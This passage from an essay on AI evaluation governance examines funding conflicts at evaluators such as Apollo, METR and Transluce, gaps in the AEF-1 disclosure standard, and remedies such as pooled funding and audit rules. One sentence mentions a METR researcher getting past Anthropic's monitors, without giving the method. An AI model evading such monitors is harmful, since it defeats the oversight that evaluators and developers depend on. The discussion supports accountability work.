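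Bak-Coleman thinks the important question is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment, a test he borrows from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. He presents no evidence that any evaluator softened a finding to please a donor. Transluce's figures partly support his point about legitimacy. Transluce gets 38% of its revenue from employees of two AI companies, so it has financial ties to the industry even though it has no contract with either company.

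Still, a donation from an AI company's employee puts a different kind of pressure on an evaluator than a contract with the company does. The company can cancel the contract over one bad report. Thirty employees who each give their own money would have to decide separately to stop, and some may donate precisely because they want outsiders to check their employer. The difference shrinks when one donor provides most of the money. An evaluator with many ties to the industry can also embarrass an AI company, as METR did when it published how its researcher had got past Anthropic's monitors.

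Apollo had ties to AI companies through its funding before it had shareholders. Open Philanthropy, its largest known donor, distributed the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Macroscopic Ventures, now an Apollo shareholder, has also invested in Anthropic. The change replaced an indirect link with a somewhat more direct one, because shareholders, unlike donors, can vote.

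People involved with the Forum answered Bak-Coleman privately by directing him to AEF-1. He was not satisfied. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists what he considers loopholes in the 19-page standard:

- Evaluators must disclose whether they currently work for the AI company or a direct competitor, but the checklist does not ask about a job they have just left or one they are hoping to get. Scientific journals commonly ask about past interests too, and one that he cites goes back 48 months.
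- The company under evaluation may not control the evaluator, but nothing expressly bars a competitor from doing so. Goodfire, for instance, is assessing OpenAI's models and took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. Goodfire would have to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it.
- The standard does not deal with the hope of being invited back.
- Donors may own undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

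Bak-Coleman's best example is a METR assessment of Anthropic during which one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment, which doesn't cover job talks. But Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have revealed the talks anyway. The case shows a gap in the checklist more than a lack of candour at METR.

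The hope of being invited back is the most serious item on the list because it affects every evaluator, whatever its legal form or source of income. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot but still needs OpenAI's permission for the fuller assessment planned for 2027. Bak-Coleman is right that a disclosure form cannot remove this pressure. Readers would also learn nothing from an evaluator stating in every report that it hopes to be invited back.

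For Apollo, AEF-1 is much less strict than the open letter. Apollo would presumably have to disclose a Watcher contract with OpenAI as a potential conflict of interest. The contract would break the standard only if it gave OpenAI organisational or financial control over Apollo, which a single software contract would not normally do.

### Who should choose and pay the evaluator

The proposed remedies differ mainly in who chooses the evaluator, who pays and who checks the work.

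| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's usual contracts | The AI company | The AI company | Nobody routinely |
| Gujarat's old system | The plant | The plant | Nobody routinely |
| Gujarat's experiment | Random assignment | A central pool | Technicians who repeated some measurements |
| Audits of US listed companies | Independent directors | The company | A national oversight board |
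| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | The fund | AI companies jointly | Accreditation bodies, eventually |

Financial auditing is the most developed of these systems. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 let American listed companies keep paying their auditors, but required a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to hire them. The partner in charge of an audit has to rotate off after five years. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms and can punish them. The Act also bars auditors from selling many other services to a company they audit, including the design of its financial information systems, because they would be auditing their own work. An equivalent rule for AI would stop Apollo from selling Watcher to any company whose models or monitoring it assesses.

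Koivula and Tlaie want to go further and stop AI companies from paying evaluators directly. Each leading company would instead put about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund run by an independent non-profit. In 2025, they calculated that this came to roughly $10–50 million per company. Meta has forecast capital spending of up to $145 billion for 2026, so it would contribute up to $72.5 million if all of that counted as spending on general-purpose AI. The non-profit would use the fund to select and pay assessors and would rotate them after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel.

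Apollo has already received pooled money through its grant from the AI Safety Fund, which Koivula and Tlaie take as their model. A pool would remove the fear of losing a particular client's fees, the pressure that Apollo's four rules do least to address. But as long as contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes a finding can leave the pool, and all the contributors share an interest in assessors who aren't too demanding. Apollo's knowledge of OpenAI's training also comes from more than two years of working together, and under rotation a new assessor would need time to learn where to look. The fund wouldn't give assessors access either, so OpenAI could pay its full share and still show the chosen assessor only one part of one model's training.

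*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), focuses mainly on auditors' access. Its many co-authors include Charlotte Stix and Matteo Pistillo of Apollo. The proposal defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the first level, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the AI company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and look at the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, but at the fourth an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

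OpenAI's pilot with Apollo seems to fall somewhere between the first two levels of this scale. Apollo gets unusual access to unreleased models and training data, but it doesn't see the whole company. The levels would help readers avoid treating a narrow examination as proof that nothing is wrong. However, they only protect against a company that deceives its auditor, not an auditor who is willing to be lenient.

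To protect auditors' independence from the companies that pay them, Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards: compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the accounting oversight board. They expect both for-profit and non-profit auditors to take part, so they don't think Apollo's legal form disqualifies it. But they want other ways of paying auditors to be explored urgently, which suggests that they don't consider disclosure enough.

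Legislation can make outside evaluation compulsory, which voluntary schemes cannot. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Under such a law, an AI company can no longer punish an evaluator by giving up outside evaluation altogether, but it can still hire a more lenient one the next year unless someone else chooses the evaluator. Gujarat's audits were compulsory too, and under the old system they were mostly worthless. A legal duty will also attract new firms, and some of them will compete by charging less and being more accommodating.

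Apollo does not have to wait for any of this. It could publish each year what share of its revenue comes from frontier AI companies, as Transluce does, and extend its rule on grants and investments to cover product sales. How much revenue it would lose depends on who buys Watcher. Transluce's list of frontier developers has only seven companies, and Apollo eventually wants to sell to businesses of every kind, so giving up those seven as customers might not reduce its revenue much in the long run.

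The more awkward problem is that a ban on selling to frontier AI companies would hurt Apollo's mission by keeping Watcher out of the places where it might matter most. Apollo worries most about models that AI companies use internally before release, and a good monitor could do more to prevent a catastrophe there than in an ordinary software firm. Apollo could give these companies the software for free, or publish its methods so that they could build their own monitors. Either would remove the revenue that creates the conflict, but if a company used Apollo's software, another evaluator would still have to judge whether it worked.
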